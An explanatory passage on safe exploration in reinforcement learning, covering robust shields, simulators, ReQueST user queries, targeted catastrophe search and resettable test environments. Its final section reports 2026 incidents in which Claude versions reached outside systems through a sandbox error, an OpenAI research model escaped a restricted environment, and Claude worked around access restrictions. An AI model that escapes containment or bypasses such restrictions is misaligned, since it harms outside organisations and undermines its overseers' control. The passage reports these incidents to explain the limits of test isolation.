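where N is the number of times the records show that action in that state, and δ is the accepted chance that this particular interval misses the truth. For a model with 800 possible transitions and an overall confidence of 90%, δ is 0.1/800. The margin is then about 70 percentage points after 10 records, 22 after 100 and 7 after 1,000.

Like other robust shields, this one blocks an action if the worst-case chance of missing the target or entering an unsafe state is above a limit. The limit was 20% in three of the four experiments. At that limit, an action needs more than 120 records to pass, even if its estimated risk is zero.

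When an action has no records, the shield in effect treats the worst result on the list of possible transitions as the outcome, and permits the action if that result is safe.

Galesloot and colleagues apply the shield to the baseline as well, and divide the probability of any blocked action equally among the permitted ones. If the shield blocks drug Z, the probability of choosing it falls from 10% to zero.

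One study compared shielded and unshielded learners on four simulated tasks, with 1,000 runs for each experiment. The shield helped most when records were scarce. In the largest task, a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, the average result of the worst 1% of shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs, whatever the amount of data. In Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it, shielded agents with few records almost never fell into a hole, but they didn't reach the goal either. With more records, they did as well as the unshielded agents.

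The records in these tests came from baselines that often acted at random. They did so half the time in Frozen Lake and Pac-Man, and 95% of the time in a task where a boat has to stay close to a waterfall without going over. Overlap was high because the simulated boat could go over the edge as often as necessary. Logs from careful plant operators contain far fewer risky trials, so a shield made from them would block many more actions.

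The adaptive shield from Brorholt and colleagues also builds on a method for offline data, but its records come from the agent's own trials.

### Trials inside a model

Designers can use a simulator where the records have a gap. A controller can crack a simulated vessel a million times without hurting anyone, so forced exploration is safe again. What the controller learns about the real vessel depends on where the simulator's prediction for B comes from.

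A physics-based simulator needs the thickness of the vessel wall as an input. Suppose it predicts that B cracks any vessel with a wall thinner than 14 mm and leaves thicker ones intact. The controller can then find out which kind of plant it is in by measuring the wall instead of trying B. If an ultrasonic gauge shows a wall of 16 mm, the controller can give up its false pessimism before anyone uses B. This conclusion holds if the simulator is right about how such walls crack under the conditions B creates, which nobody has observed in this vessel.

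A model learned from data may be much less useful. A neural network trained on a thousand days of setting A will output a prediction for any input, including setting B, but nothing in the training data would have corrected a wrong prediction for B. A million simulated trials of B would then measure that prediction very precisely but add no evidence about the vessel. SOOPER, which trains inside a learned model, therefore adds a penalty for the model's uncertainty.

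Even a good model becomes unreliable over long runs. If it predicts each step correctly with 99% probability, it gets all 100 steps of a run right only about 37% of the time.

### Asking a person about imagined behaviour

An agent may also be wrong about which outcomes are bad. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, present a method called ReQueST for an agent that doesn't know which states are good or unsafe, and a user who knows but has little time to answer questions. It has three steps:

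1. The agent learns a model of how its environment works from recorded behaviour. In most of the experiments, this was a large number of random actions.
2. The agent uses the model to compose imagined sequences of behaviour. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and a group of neural networks learns to predict the labels. This repeats until the user is satisfied.
3. The agent plans its actions with both models and starts work.

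To compose a question, the agent looks for the imagined sequence τ that maximises

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau).$$

Here p(τ) is the sequence's probability according to the model of the environment, so a large λ keeps the question realistic. J measures how useful the answer would be. The agent alternates between four versions of J, which favour sequences that the networks disagree on, that differ from everything the user has labelled so far, that the agent predicts will be very good, or that it predicts will be very bad.

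Showing the user sequences that the agent predicts will be very good exposes false optimism, because the user can mark a supposedly excellent plan as unsafe. Showing sequences that it predicts will be very bad can expose false pessimism. If the controller wrongly predicts that steam from a relief valve is a disaster, it will eventually present a steaming valve as one of its worst predicted outcomes, and the engineer can label it neutral. Reddy and colleagues include these questions mainly to collect more examples of unsafe states and to let the user check what the agent treats as dangerous.

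ReQueST also avoids the long wait for rare catastrophes that Saunders and colleagues faced, because it can generate as many imagined examples as needed.

The clearest test was a navigation task on a square. During training, the agent started in the lower left corner, close to its goal and far from a trap in the upper right. In the final test, it started in the upper right and had to get around the trap. Two comparison methods collected user feedback only on states the agent had visited. They never learned to recognise any unsafe state, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe states without visiting any while collecting feedback, and its agent never entered the trap.

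Reddy and colleagues also got better results than the comparison methods in a car-racing game and in recognising handwritten digits that did not appear in the training environment. But their simulated users always gave the correct label, and they ran each experiment with only three random seeds. They designed the navigation task as a sanity check in which only unrealistic questions could succeed. In the racing game, strictly realistic questions worked best. Real users would probably find distorted pictures of a racetrack hard to judge.

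The questioning is safe, but the agent first needs data to build its model of the environment. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that random actions at this stage may lead it into unsafe states. They argue that one model can serve many later tasks, so the risk isn't repeated for each one, though this doesn't help an owner who has only one vessel to risk. They also argue that designers could use safe demonstrations or records of past failures instead of random actions.

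ReQueST's results carry over to real behaviour if the user judges imagined states as they would judge real ones, and if the model correctly predicts which actions lead to those states. For setting B, only the second condition is in doubt. The engineer already knows that a cracked vessel is unsafe, but labelling it unsafe provides no evidence about whether B would crack it.

### Looking for rare catastrophes before deployment

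Some policies are dangerous only in situations too rare for ordinary testing to find. Exploration-only training addresses this by separating exploration from deployment. While exploring, the learner can try catastrophic policies and observe the results, because the trials are simulated or human overseers only evaluate the proposed actions. It then chooses one policy for deployment. Only that policy is judged, and it must almost never cause a catastrophe.

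The search is much faster if the tester concentrates on situations that might be dangerous. Suppose a policy cracks the vessel only when the coolant pump fails during a cold start, which happens in one batch in 100,000. If simulated batches follow the natural frequencies, the tester needs about 300,000 for a 95% chance of seeing a crack. If the tester suspects the pump and devotes 1% of the batches to this situation, 299 batches give the same chance. To estimate the real failure rate, the tester uses importance weighting again, this time for situations instead of actions, and gives each crack a weight of 0.00001/0.01, or one thousandth.

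A simple bound shows how much this can save. Suppose rewards are at most 1, the accepted risk of catastrophe is one in a thousand, and the chosen policy may fall short of the best by 0.1. With natural frequencies, the bound on the number of trials is proportional to

$$\left(1+\tfrac{1}{0.001}\right)^2\approx 1{,}000{,}000.$$

With a targeted search, it is proportional to

$$\bigl(1+a\,(1+0.1)\bigr)^2,$$

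where a measures how far off the tester's suspicions may be. With a at 10, the tester may underestimate a dangerous situation's share of all the danger by up to a factor of ten. The bound is then proportional to 144, about 7,000 times less. The real saving is probably smaller, because the first bound takes no advantage of the fact that catastrophes are rare.

The tester must not overlook any danger completely, which is the overlap condition in another form. If nobody thinks of the pump, the search may never include it, and no finite value of a covers the mistake. The argument also assumes that the tester knows how often each situation occurs in real use and that at least one available policy never causes a catastrophe.

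A search of this kind mainly reveals where people were too optimistic about a policy, but it can also provide evidence that a feared policy is safe. Passing tests in the situations where the policy is most likely to fail is much better evidence than thousands of uneventful ordinary runs. The evidence is only as good as the tester's list of suspected failures and the simulator or overseers used to judge the results.

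### Test environments that can be reset

Engineers can sometimes test setting B on a spare vessel behind a blast wall instead of simulating it. If the vessel cracks, they lose only the spare. This is easier with software, where the agent works in an isolated copy of a computer system and another program restores the copy after each run. Every mistake inside the copy is recoverable, so it makes sense to try everything. The result from the spare vessel applies to the real one if the two match in every way that affects the outcome. A spare from a different batch, or one without twenty years of wear, might survive when the real vessel would not.

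Resetting a test environment restores only what is inside it. If an agent sends an email or deletes a stranger's files, the reset doesn't undo the harm, so errors are recoverable only while the isolation holds. Even a small chance of a leak adds up over many runs. If each run has a one in a million chance of affecting the outside world, there is a 95% chance that at least one of three million runs will do so.

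AI companies test language models in environments like these, and in 2026 several of those environments failed to contain the models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which versions of Claude, the company's AI model, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access to the open internet. One incident happened in January, and Anthropic found it only months later.

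In September, another AI company, OpenAI, paused the training of its most powerful models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause to a research model that had escaped a restricted training environment. In October, Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reported that the company would no longer let its most powerful models use the internet during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out the new arrangements.

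Restrictions also failed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

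These were failures of isolation or restriction, not evidence about random exploration, but they matter for any plan to try harmful actions in a setting where they are supposed to be harmless. An agent that has been told its environment is sealed may do things there that would be reckless anywhere else, so if the isolation fails, that assurance makes the situation more dangerous.

Cutting off live access makes a test environment easier to isolate, but it also makes the test less like real use. If an agent has been tested only on copies of websites, its developers have to assume that it will behave the same way on live ones.
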